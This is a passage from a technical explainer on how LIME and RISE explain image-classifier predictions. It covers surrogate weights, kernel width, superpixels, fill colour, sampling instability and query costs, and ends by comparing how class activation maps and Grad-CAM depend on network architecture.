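A surrogate with an intercept of 0.1, a weight of 0.8 on A and weights of 0 on B and C reproduces the scores of all eight copies. It gives 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 when A is visible and 0.1 when A is hidden. Because every error is zero, the kernel doesn't affect the fit, and LIME highlights only A.

### The paper and the software

Most people use LIME through its published code, whose default settings for images differ from those described in the paper. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) analyses the code rather than the paper's version.

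| Step | Paper of 2016 | Default code for images |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to hide | Draw a random number of superpixels to keep, then draw the superpixels | Toss a fair coin for each superpixel |
| Covering hidden superpixels | Grey | The superpixel's own mean colour |
| Distance in the kernel | L2 | Cosine, with a width of 0.25 |
| Fitting | Lasso, then least squares on $K$ superpixels | Ridge regression on all superpixels |

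Ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks them but rarely makes any of them zero. Users normally look at the five superpixels with the largest positive weights. The default code makes 1,000 altered copies of the image, and each copy needs a separate run of the classifier, so LIME is slower than a class activation map. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

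### The guitar photograph and the recall test

Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known image example is a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. Inception's three most probable classes were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). LIME explained each class separately, with $K = 10$. For "electric guitar" it highlighted the fretboard, which electric and acoustic guitars share. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this explanation should increase trust in the classifier because it makes the wrong top label look reasonable. The example shows that the explanation is plausible, but it can't show whether it is faithful, since nobody knows independently what Inception used.

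"Why Should I Trust You?" tests LIME's faithfulness on text, where LIME hides words instead of superpixels. The experiment used two kinds of interpretable model, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, trained to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs. Each model used at most ten words for any one review, and those words were known. On average, LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of them, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler procedure that removed one influential word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often doesn't affect the prediction.

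This is good evidence that the method works when its units match those of the model. It is weaker evidence about image classifiers, because superpixels, unlike words, are not ready-made units, and because a logistic regression is close to the linear surrogate that LIME fits. The test also measured only recall, so it did not penalise LIME for listing words that the model had ignored.

### What the weights converge to

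Garreau and Mardaoui asked what LIME would report if it could make an unlimited number of copies. They prove that the weights settle around fixed values, and they give a formula for these values that holds for any classifier with bounded scores. The formula is simplest when the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally:

$$w_j = 2 \left( \mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z'_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(z)] \right)$$

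The weight of superpixel $j$ is twice the difference between the average score of the copies in which it is visible and the average score of all copies. In the worked example, the average is 0.9 with A visible and 0.5 overall, so A's weight is 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8. For B and C, both averages are 0.5, so their weights are zero.

The formula also shows how LIME treats evidence that extends over several superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui considered a detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels of some shape are bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape extends over $p$ superpixels, each of them gets about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is 0.5 for two and 0.125 for four. The weight halves even if only a tiny part of the shape crosses into a second superpixel. LIME still picks out the right superpixels for this detector,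 but when the shape extends over many of them, the weights become so small that sampling noise can hide them.

For a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a coefficient and adds up the results, the weight of a superpixel is:

$$w_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u (x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

Here $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the superpixel, $\lambda_u$ is the classifier's coefficient for pixel $u$, and $x_u$ and $\bar{x}_u$ are the pixel's original value and its replacement. The formula closely resembles integrated gradients, which averages the gradient of the score along a straight path between the original image and a replacement image, then multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore expected LIME's weights to resemble the sum of the integrated gradients over each superpixel when the classifier's score changes smoothly.

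The Jaccard index measured the overlap between the two methods' top five superpixels by dividing the number they shared by the number of distinct superpixels in both lists. The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for a 12-layer network on the same small images, and 0.35 for Inception on full-size photographs, where two random lists would score about 0.05. The two methods thus give nearly the same results for simple networks but share only about half of their top five superpixels for large ones. For a classifier built from decision trees, the similarity disappears because the gradient is zero everywhere.

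### Kernel width

With a narrower kernel, LIME can give quite different weights. Suppose the score is 0.9 if A and B are both visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Or suppose either one is enough for 0.9, as with two cows in one photograph. The table shows the weight of A under each rule (B's is the same) with the L2 kernel and unlimited copies.

| Rule | Hiding A alone | LIME, $\sigma = 0.5$ | LIME, $\sigma = 1$ | LIME, all copies equal |
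|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both needed | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Either A or B enough | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

With a narrow kernel, LIME is almost equivalent to covering one region at a time, so it misses repeated evidence, as occlusion does. A wide kernel finds both cows because it takes full account of copies in which one cow is already hidden. But it gives the same weights under both rules, and only the intercepts differ (−0.1 and 0.3), which a heatmap doesn't show. Neither width is correct in general, so the user has to choose between measuring the effect of small changes to this image and averaging over large ones.

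### Superpixels

LIME can only explain a prediction by which superpixels are present or absent. This works when the prediction depends on an object or a patch of background, such as snow behind a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues give the counterexample of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no list of superpixels describes the classifier's rule.

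Even where superpixels could express the rule, their boundaries may be in the wrong places. Chockler and colleagues point out that LIME never refines the initial segmentation, so if the superpixels are too large, the explanation includes irrelevant pixels. The usual segmentation algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, group pixels by colour and position, which can cut an object into pieces or merge it with its surroundings.

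In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on scanned invoices, budgets and forms classified by a ResNet-50. They compared the two standard algorithms with boxes around detected text and with a plain grid. Agreement is the average rank correlation between the weights from repeated runs. Fit ($R^2$) is the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces. The insertion score is higher if the class score rises quickly when regions are restored in order of importance, starting with the most important.

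| Regions | Agreement between runs | Fit ($R^2$) | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The documents also contain identification codes, which classifiers are known to use as a shortcut. Text boxes and grids revealed this shortcut, which superpixels often hid. Part of the gain in agreement probably comes from having fewer weights to estimate. When Telnoff and colleagues combined text boxes with a background grid, agreement fell from 0.84 with a 4 by 4 grid to 0.62 with a 30 by 10 grid. Still, a plain grid did better than superpixels on all three measures, even though it ignores the content of the page.

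For photographs, a newer option is to replace LIME's superpixels with segments from a segmentation foundation model, a large network trained to outline objects in almost any image. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) did this with Segment Anything. It explained an EfficientNet classifier's predictions for 100 selected ImageNet photographs, using about the same number of segments for every algorithm. Removing the highlighted segments changed the predicted class for 72 photographs, compared with 33 to 44 for four conventional algorithms. In a study, 87 participants rated the new explanations 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.99 to 3.25 for the others.

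These gains are smaller than they look. The new explanations covered 17% of the image on average and the conventional ones 12% to 15%, so the deletion test removed more of the picture. In the reverse test, which keeps only the highlighted segments, the classifier kept its answer for 77 photographs with the new explanations and 79 with one conventional algorithm. The ratings measure how plausible an explanation looks, not how faithfully it reflects the classifier, and people naturally prefer complete objects. Knab and colleagues caution that the method may do worse than ordinary superpixels where recognising the relevant features takes specialist knowledge.

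LIME's explanations also depend on the number of superpixels. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *SAM* that changing this number made LIME's average insertion score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the random seed did. They also report that single heatmaps often changed with the seed, but averaging the scores over 1,735 images before comparing them largely cancelled out the random differences between individual explanations.

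### Fill colour

Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear classifiers implies that a superpixel receives no weight if its replacement looks the same as the original. This can happen in uniform regions when LIME uses its default replacement, the mean colour, because covering plain beige with beige changes nothing. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight fill colours, including black and several kinds of average, on a photograph of a plaster that the classifier labelled "band-aid". None led LIME to rank the plaster as the most important superpixel. The outline of a covered region can also reveal what was there.

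Flat patches also make the copies unlike any photograph the classifier has seen, so LIME partly learns how the classifier responds to masked pictures. Agarwal and Nguyen examined 100,000 grey-masked copies in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) and found that the classifier's answers were heavily concentrated on a few classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze". Their method, LIME-G, uses a generative network to fill the gaps with plausible content (inpainting). Inpainting made the heatmaps change much less when the number of superpixels went from 50 to 150.

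Lindl and colleagues used a newer inpainting network in a method they call LILI. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal activations for real and altered images. Lower scores mean more realistic images, and LILI scored 6.7, compared with 30.5 for ordinary LIME and 56.5 for LIME-G. LILI ranked the plaster first. But good inpainting can restore what it should remove. In a photograph of rose hips, the network rebuilt the fruit from a few pixels left at the edges, so Lindl and colleagues enlarged each mask by several pixels. Inpainting also makes the explanation depend on a second network's prediction of what would plausibly fill the masked area.

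### Instability across repeated runs

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because the kernel gives distant copies little weight. Later measurements suggest that the kernel can cause instability. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the top 20 superpixels from each run. With a kernel width of 0.25 and more than 2,000 copies, the average Jaccard index was about 0.4, or roughly 11 shared superpixels out of 20. The surrogate's fit was close to zero. Removing the kernel made the results more stable.

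The reason is that random copies are rarely close to the original. With 20 superpixels, a typical copy has ten hidden. Tan and colleagues use the L2 distance, which at a kernel width of 0.25 gives such a copy a weight of about $10^{-70}$. The copies then contribute almost nothing to the fit, and the ridge penalty pulls all the superpixels' coefficients towards zero, so their order is largely random.

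This result may not apply to LIME's default settings. Garreau and Mardaoui found that the code uses the cosine distance, which gives a copy with half its superpixels hidden a weight of about 0.5. LIME also makes 1,000 copies by default, far more than the roughly 100 superpixels, so they treat the ridge penalty as negligible. However, Telnoff and colleagues found low agreement with Quickshift, which shows that LIME can still produce poor results with a different distance, fill colour and type of image.

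Tan and colleagues address this by drawing copies near the original and weighting them all equally. One version keeps each superpixel with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, which would give the same explanation as LIME with an unlimited number of copies. They report stable results with 200 to 400 copies. At a width of $\sigma = 0.25$, however, this formula would hide a given superpixel only about once in nine million draws, so nearly every copy would be the intact image. Stability at that width is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation. The comparisons at larger widths are more informative, and the new version also needed fewer copies than LIME in those.

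*S-LIME* (2021) instead uses a statistical test to decide how many copies are needed. When a random forest classified medical data with 30 features, different runs of ordinary LIME sometimes ranked different features as most important. S-LIME selected the same top four features in all 20 runs. Tan and colleagues note that this stability requires a lot of extra computing time.

Stable weights can still be wrong. In the document experiment, SLIC gave more consistent weights than Quickshift, but its surrogate fitted the classifier less well. Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested showing users an estimate of the fit alongside the explanation. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports this estimate for every image, on the grounds that LIME's weights are meaningful only if the surrogate approximates the original model. A low $R^2$ is a clear reason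 to distrust the weights, but a high $R^2$ shows only that the surrogate predicts the classifier's response to masked copies.

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys nearly 50 variants of LIME. Half had no public code, and many papers compared their variant only with the original method, so it is hard to tell which changes help most. Knab and colleagues compared four versions directly in their experiments with Segment Anything. They combined each segmentation algorithm with ordinary LIME, S-LIME, GLIME and a Bayesian version, on images with about 21 segments each. Out of 100 photographs, the number that passed the deletion test changed by at most two when they switched the version of LIME, but by up to 40 when they switched the segmentation algorithm.

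## How does RISE explain a prediction?

RISE hides parts of an image with thousands of random masks and records the class score for each masked copy. It then gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which that pixel was visible. Unlike LIME, it needs no superpixels and fits no surrogate model. The heatmap ranks the parts of one image, but its values have no natural zero. A stable map also takes several times as many runs of the classifier as LIME uses by default.

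### Importance as an average score

A mask $M$ has the size of the image and contains a 1 for each pixel to keep and a 0 for each pixel to hide. Multiplying the image $x$ by the mask, written $x \odot M$, leaves the kept pixels as they are and sets the others to zero. Zero means black in an ordinary image, but a mid-grey if the software has already subtracted the average colour, as it often does for neural networks. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of pixel $\lambda$ as the expected class score over random masks, given that the pixel is visible:

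$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1 \right]$$

If the score tends to be high whenever a pixel is visible, the pixel probably supports the class. Three steps turn the definition into a procedure:

1. Write the expectation as a sum over all possible masks $m$: $R(\lambda) = \frac{1}{P[M(\lambda)=1]} \sum_m f(x \odot m) \, P[M = m, M(\lambda) = 1]$.
2. The joint probability in this sum is zero for masks that hide the pixel and $P[M=m]$ for masks that show it, so it equals $m(\lambda) P[M=m]$. The probability that the pixel is visible equals the mean of the mask at that point, $\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]$.
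3. Replace the sum over all masks by an average over $N$ random ones.

The result is:

$$R(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N \, \mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i) \, M_i(\lambda)$$

RISE makes the heatmap by weighting each mask by the classifier's score for the masked image, adding up the weighted masks, and dividing the sum by the number of masks and by the mean mask.

### Generating the masks

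The obvious way to make a mask would be to toss a coin for every pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid this because small scattered changes to pixel values can make a classifier's score vary a lot, and because the number of possible masks would be enormous. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and therefore $2^{50176}$ masks, so a sample of a few thousand would give a poor estimate. They use coarser masks instead:

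1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 with probability one half, otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, so that each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Bilinear interpolation fills in the values between cells by averaging their neighbours.
3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, which shifts the mask by up to 32 pixels in each direction.

After interpolation the mask also contains values between 0 and 1, which dim a pixel without hiding it. The mask therefore adds no sharp edges to the image, and the random shift puts the cell boundaries in a different place each time. This gives a smooth map instead of a grid of 49 blocks. But neighbouring pixels nearly always appear and disappear together, so RISE cannot reliably separate details much smaller than a cell, and an irrelevant pixel next to an important one also receives a high value.

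Petsiuk and colleagues settled by experiment on 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Later work uses other settings. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which uses RISE as a control when comparing architectures, draws 4,000 masks from an 8 by 8 grid. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 6,000 masks from a 6 by 6 grid and keeps each cell with a probability of only 0.1.

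### A worked example

The image from the LIME example has three regions, A, B and C. The classifier gives "cow" a score of 0.9 if A is visible and 0.1 if it is not. Each region is independently visible half the time, so all eight combinations are equally likely.

A is visible in four combinations, and the score is 0.9 each time, so RISE gives A a value of 0.9. B is also visible in four combinations, but A is visible in only two of them. The scores are therefore 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.5, so B's value is 0.5. C's value is also 0.5, for the same reason.

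B and C have no influence on the score, but they receive 0.5 rather than zero because RISE gives an irrelevant region the average score over all masks. This average depends on the image and the class, so 0.5 can mark the most important region in one map and an irrelevant region in another. A value is therefore meaningful only relative to other values in the same map.

The range of scores can vary from one RISE map to another. In *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020), one map ran from 0.016 to 0.023 and another from 0.375 to 0.550. If software stretches both to the full colour scale, the differences within each map look equally large, although the scores in the first differ by less than 0.01.

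Their correction subtracts the average score of the copies in which the pixel was hidden:

$$R'(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1 \right] - \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 0 \right]$$

| Region | Average when visible (RISE) | Average when hidden | Difference (corrected RISE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

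Hatakeyama and colleagues prove that, with the correction, a pixel scores exactly zero if showing or hiding it never changes the class score. A negative value means the pixel counts against the class. The correction needs no further runs of the classifier, because it only changes the weight of each mask from $M_i(\lambda)/p$ to $(M_i(\lambda)-p)/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the keep probability. xaitk-saliency's *RISEStack*, an open-source implementation of RISE, applies it by default. The correction doesn't change how the pixels rank with unlimited masks, so it matters mainly to users who want to read the values or compare maps.

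### How the keep probability changes the explanation

The keep probability has a similar effect to the kernel width in LIME. Suppose again that the score is 0.9 only if A and B are both visible and 0.1 otherwise, or alternatively that either one is enough for 0.9. The corrected RISE values for A (B's are the same) are:

| Keep probability | A and B both needed | Either A or B enough |
|---|---|---|
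| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

With a low keep probability, RISE favours regions that are sufficient by themselves, because the rest of the image is usually hidden. It behaves more like occlusion when the probability is high, favouring regions the classifier needs. At Petsiuk and colleagues' setting of one half, the corrected map is the same under both rules, and so is LIME's map with a wide kernel. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes this kind of information loss as the remaining weakness of methods that hide parts of an image, since they usually reduce their measurements to one score per region.

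Two RISE maps made with different keep probabilities therefore measure different things. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends reporting the number, size and spacing of the masks with every explanation. The table suggests researchers should report the keep probability too.

### A black sheep and a bird

Petsiuk and colleagues open their paper with two wrong or doubtful labels from a ResNet-50. The first is from the photograph in which the network based the label "cow" on a black sheep. The maps showed that the network had recognised only the white sheep as sheep. In the second photograph, which shows two birds, the network gave "bird" a score of 100% and "person" a score of 39%. The map for "person" highlighted mainly the bird on the left.

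In both cases the map shows which part of the image caused the mistake, which the label alone can't. It doesn't show whether the bird's shape, posture or colour made it look like a person, because all three occupy the same pixels. Anyone with access to the classifier could test the location by covering only that bird and checking whether the score for "person" falls.

Hatakeyama and colleagues extended RISE to separate colour from position. Their method, MC-RISE, covers the hidden cells with colours from a fixed set and computes a map for each colour. For a stop sign, the maps indicated that the red around its edge contributed strongly to the label and the other colours contributed less.

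RISE can also explain outputs other than class scores, because it needs only a number for each masked copy. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a program that writes captions, using the probability of the next word as the score. For a street scene with a horse and carriage, they obtained separate maps for "horse", "carriage" and "white", although "white" was not in the caption.

### RISE, LIME and occlusion as one family

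*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods work by removing parts of the input and measuring the effect. The methods differ in how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Occlusion, LIME and RISE all examine the prediction for a single input, so they differ only in how they remove features and summarise their influence.

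| Method | What replaces hidden regions | How the method summarises a region's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Fall in the score when only that region is hidden |
| LIME (images) | A default value chosen by the user, such as grey | Weight in a fitted linear model |
| RISE | Zeros | Average score when the region is visible |

The last column also determines how much computation each method needs. For an image with $d$ regions, occlusion needs one altered copy per region, whereas exact values for LIME or RISE would require all $2^d$ combinations of regions. For a 7 by 7 grid, occlusion needs 49 copies and the exact values would need about 560 trillion, so LIME and RISE use random samples.

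Covert and colleagues also relate RISE to the Banzhaf value, a measure of a player's power in voting games. The Banzhaf value is the average score of all combinations that include a player minus the average score of those that do not. RISE calculates only the first average. Hatakeyama and colleagues' correction supplies the second, so corrected RISE is the Banzhaf value when the keep probability is one half and regions are simply on or off.

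LIME computes nearly the same quantity. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for equally weighted copies implies that RISE's value is the overall average plus half of LIME's weight. In the example, A gets 0.5 + 0.8/2 = 0.9. If the two methods used the same regions, the same fill and equal weights for all copies, they would rank the regions identically.

In practice these conditions rarely hold. Chockler and colleagues warn that RISE and LIME maps are not directly comparable because the methods have no common definition of an explanation. In *Explainable Facial Expression Recognition for People with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024), Ramis, Buades-Rubio and colleagues applied both methods to two networks that recognise facial expressions. LIME divided the image into about 30 superpixels and hid some of them with black, while RISE used a grid and hid some of its cells with grey. The RISE heatmaps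 were more blurred, but the two methods mostly highlighted the same parts of the face. The main exception was "sad" in one set of photographs, where LIME highlighted the forehead and the area around the nose, and RISE highlighted the eyes.

Ramis and colleagues take the general agreement between the two methods as a sign that the explanations are reliable. But the methods measure nearly the same thing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the classifier gives odd results for covered faces, both maps can be wrong in the same way.

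### Queries and sampling noise

According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), RISE runs the network about 8,000 times for one explanation, which makes it hard to use in real time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the method "embarrassingly parallel" because the runs do not depend on each other, so a computer can process many at once. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of runs, so someone who pays for each query to a commercial classifier still pays for all of them.

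Using fewer masks makes the map noisier. In the worked example, B's true value is 0.5, and the standard error of its estimate is about 0.08 with 100 masks and 0.012 with 4,000. Halving the error takes four times as many masks. The gap between A and B is 0.4, so even 100 masks would separate them. In a real photograph, the evidence may be spread over many of the 49 cells, each changing the score only slightly, so the noise can be as large as the differences between cells. Petsiuk and colleagues show examples in which RISE found the important features but also highlighted parts of the background, which they attribute partly to sampling.

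*GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather-forecasting models, measures this noise by comparing maps made from independent sets of masks for the same forecast. Their average correlation was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024, so maps from two runs still differed considerably even with the larger number. The test covered only nine case variants, and weather models differ from image classifiers, so the exact figures may not carry over.

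*CB-RISE* (Stanchi and colleagues, 2024) saves queries by tracking how much the map still changes as masks are added and stopping once it is stable. It reports a roughly threefold speedup. Other methods get more information from each mask. *Sparks of Explainability* proposes one that uses Sobol indices, which divide the variation in the score among the regions that cause it.

### Objects of different sizes

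RISE uses the same kind of mask whatever the image contains. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the maps can be noisy when objects vary in size. *D-CRISP* (Andres and Del Ser, 2025) measured this effect for D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors. A detector draws a box around each object and names it, and D-RISE scores each masked copy by how closely the best remaining detection matches the original in position and class.

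D-CRISP mixes RISE's random masks with masks made from superpixels. The table compares RISE and D-CRISP on COCO photographs by the share of maps whose highest point lies inside the object's bounding box. A quarter of the D-CRISP masks are random.

| Test | D-RISE | D-CRISP |
|---|---|---|
| All objects, 5,000 masks | 0.911 | 0.974 |
| All objects, 500 masks | 0.736 | 0.915 |
| Small objects | 0.941 | 0.973 |
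| Medium objects | 0.810 | 0.973 |
| Large objects | 0.863 | 0.985 |

With 500 masks, D-CRISP did about as well as D-RISE with 5,000. D-RISE did worse on medium and large objects than on small ones, probably because its 16 by 16 grid has small cells, so a random mask leaves roughly half of any large object visible and rarely hides it completely. Larger cells would help with such objects but blur the maps of small ones.

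The share of peaks inside the box measures location, not faithfulness, but D-CRISP also did better when Andres and Del Ser removed the highlighted pixels and measured the fall in the detector's score. However, superpixels bring back the problem of misplaced boundaries. In one photograph, the detector had found a person reflected in a mirror. The superpixel methods tended to highlight the whole mirror, although the person took up less than about 30% of it. D-RISE focused on the person's head. Random masks can also be reused for any number of images. Generating 5,000 of them took about 78 seconds, but only had to be done once, whereas superpixel masks have to be made again for each photograph.

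### What the masks put in place of the image

RISE's masked copies, like LIME's, don't look like ordinary photographs. The masks' soft edges reduce this problem but don't remove it. Using more masks doesn't help, because it only makes the average more precise. Stanchi and colleagues warn that black patches can lead to unexpected predictions, and the second version of their method blurs the hidden areas instead.

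Covert and colleagues point out that blurring cannot remove large objects that lack fine detail, such as mountains, and that a blurred area still depends on the pixels it is supposed to hide. A classifier that recognises a mountain by its outline would still detect it in every copy, so the map would understate the mountain's importance.

Vision transformers allow another solution. Transformer Input Sampling, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* lists among the extensions of RISE, leaves out a random subset of the image's tokens instead of painting over pixels, so the input contains no artificial patches. However, the user must be able to remove tokens inside the network, so unlike RISE, the method is not model-agnostic.

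### Choosing masks by their results

RISE draws its masks without regard to earlier scores, whereas ReX, a tool by Chockler and colleagues, uses earlier results to choose which parts of the image to test next. ReX divides the image at random into four rectangles and tests their combinations. It then subdivides the smallest combination that keeps the original label, and continues until the pieces are tiny. By default it repeats this process 20 times with different starting divisions and combines the results into a ranking of pixels.

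To compare methods, Chockler and colleagues restored pixels in each method's order of importance until the classifier returned its original label. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, this took 3.3% of the image on average with ReX's ranking and 10.3% with RISE's. For a vision transformer, the figures were 16.9% and 33.6%. This measure favours ReX, which searches specifically for small regions that are sufficient for the label. RISE averages over masks that leave about half the image visible, and its ranking is not designed to find the smallest such region.

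Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, use RISE's random masks to explain why a network treats two inputs as similar. The network represents each input as a vector, called an embedding, and a short distance between two embeddings means that the network treats the inputs as similar. Meijer and Bos mask one input, record how the distance changes, and keep only the most informative masks, which are those that bring the embeddings closest together or push them furthest apart. They add up the first group and subtract the second. In a comparison of a bee with a fly, both groups gave nearly the same pattern, so combining them doubled the number of useful masks and averaged out more of the noise.

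## How much do the methods depend on the network's architecture?

Class activation maps work with the fewest networks, Grad-CAM works with more, and LIME and RISE work with any image classifier that returns scores. However, the maps from LIME and RISE also reflect how a particular network reacts to partly covered images, so a result from one network may not hold for another.

### What the user must be able to reach

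| Method | Access needed | Networks it fits without changes |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | Last feature maps and output weights | Those with global average pooling and one linear output layer |
| Grad-CAM, HiResCAM | Feature maps and gradients of the class score | Those with a layer arranged as a grid |
| Score-CAM | Feature maps, and scores for masked copies | Those with a layer arranged as a grid |
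| LIME, RISE | Scores for altered copies | Any image classifier |

How much access a method needs to a network is a separate question from which architectures it works with. A class activation map needs less access than Grad-CAM because it doesn't use gradients, but it works with fewer networks. Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2025) also point out in *P-TAME* that methods that alter the image are not always model-agnostic. Score-CAM, for example, makes its masks from the network's feature maps.

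P-TAME trains a second network to produce the heatmaps. Once trained, this network needs a single pass per explanation, compared with 4,000 to 8,000 for RISE. Ntrougkas and colleagues call P-TAME model-agnostic because it takes no feature maps from the classifier. But they train the second network by gradient descent on the classifier's response to masked images, so gradients have to pass through the classifier. Someone who can see only the classifier's scores could run LIME or RISE but could not train P-TAME this way.

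### The cost of rebuilding a network

When Zhou and colleagues replaced the last layers of three networks to obtain class activation maps, the networks made more mistakes on ImageNet:

| Network | Top-1 error before | Top-1 error after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% |
| AlexNet with two further convolutional layers | 42.6% | 44.9% |

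Zhou and colleagues describe the usual loss in accuracy as 1–2%. That figure is closer to the rise in top-5 error (0.8 points for VGG and 1.9 for GoogLeNet) than to the rise in top-1 error shown in the table. AlexNet lost the most because it relied more on its fully connected layers, and adding two convolutional layers recovered most of the loss.

GoogLeNet already ended in average pooling, so it could have produced class activation maps without changes. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from it to get a grid of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. The modified network classified images less accurately, but its finer maps lowered the top-5 localisation error from 49.3% to 43.0%.

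Selvaraju and colleagues presented Grad-CAM as a way to avoid this trade-off, since it leaves the network and its accuracy unchanged. This argument is weaker today because many newer networks end in pooling anyway, and class activation maps need that pooling step but not convolution. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) examined five of these newer networks, including two that use self-attention, and showed that class activation maps work without modification on one of those two, the Swin transformer.

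### What the grid holds beyond the image's label

In a pooling network, the output layer can also classify each cell of the final grid separately. With $b_c$ as the bias for class $c$ and $Z$ as the number of cells, the local score of a cell and the class score of the image are:

$$s_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y) + b_c, \qquad S_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{x,y} s_c(x,y)$$

A cell's local score is its value in the class activation map plus the bias. A class activation map shows these values for one class at a time. Karjauv computes the local scores for all classes and labels each cell with the highest-scoring class, which produces a coarse map of labels. In one photograph, cells over a spider were labelled "garden spider" and cells over its web "spider web", although the network labelled the whole image only "garden spider".

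The grid often contains the right class even when the classifier labels the whole image wrongly. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong, a ResNet-50 labelled only 7.2% of images correctly, but the correct class came first in at least one cell for 38.9%. For the Swin network, the figures were 18.0% and 51.1%. Karjauv suggests that averaging over the grid outweighs local evidence for the correct class. However, the comparison favours the grid, because only one of its 49 cells has to be correct. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, only 33.7% of the ResNet-50's cells on the object had the correct class.

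Karjauv also trained networks on artificial images that each contained three to five symbols and were labelled with only one of them, chosen at random. The choice can't be predicted from the image, so the best possible accuracy is about 26%, which a ResNet-18 reached. Yet for 94% of the cells on symbols, the network predicted a symbol that was there. It had learned to recognise every symbol, but its accuracy on whole images could not show this.

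Class activation maps depend on the network's architecture because the image's score is the average of the local scores only if a single linear layer follows the pooling. When Karjauv replaced this layer in a ResNet-18 with three layers, accuracy on whole images rose from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of correct cells on the object fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. A more complex output layer can combine evidence from different places after the pooling, so a single cell no longer has to be recognisable by itself.

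Second, a cell's position is a less reliable guide to where its evidence came from in a transformer than in a convolutional network. The Swin network assigned the correct class to at least one cell outside the object's box in 89.2% of ImageNet photographs. After Karjauv covered the object, this share fell to 35.8%. Self-attention had therefore probably carried much of the evidence in the background cells over from the object. For the ResNet-50, the share fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%. A bright background cell in a Swin network's class activation map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the background.

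### Classifiers that return only scores or labels

If an interface returns only scores, a user can still run occlusion, LIME and RISE, but not the methods that need feature maps. If it lists only the top few classes, "cow" may drop off the list for a masked copy of the image, and the user then knows only that the score for "cow" is lower than those shown.

An interface that returns a label without a score leaves much less to work with. The user can record 1 if a masked copy keeps the label and 0 if it does not, and give these numbers to LIME or RISE. The map then shows which regions the label depends on, but not how much each region adds to the score. Suppose a classifier chooses between "cow" and "horse", and an image has two regions that matter:

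| Visible regions | Score for "cow" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Face and legs | 0.9 | Cow |
| Face | 0.7 | Cow |
| Legs | 0.4 | Horse |
| Neither | 0.2 | Horse |

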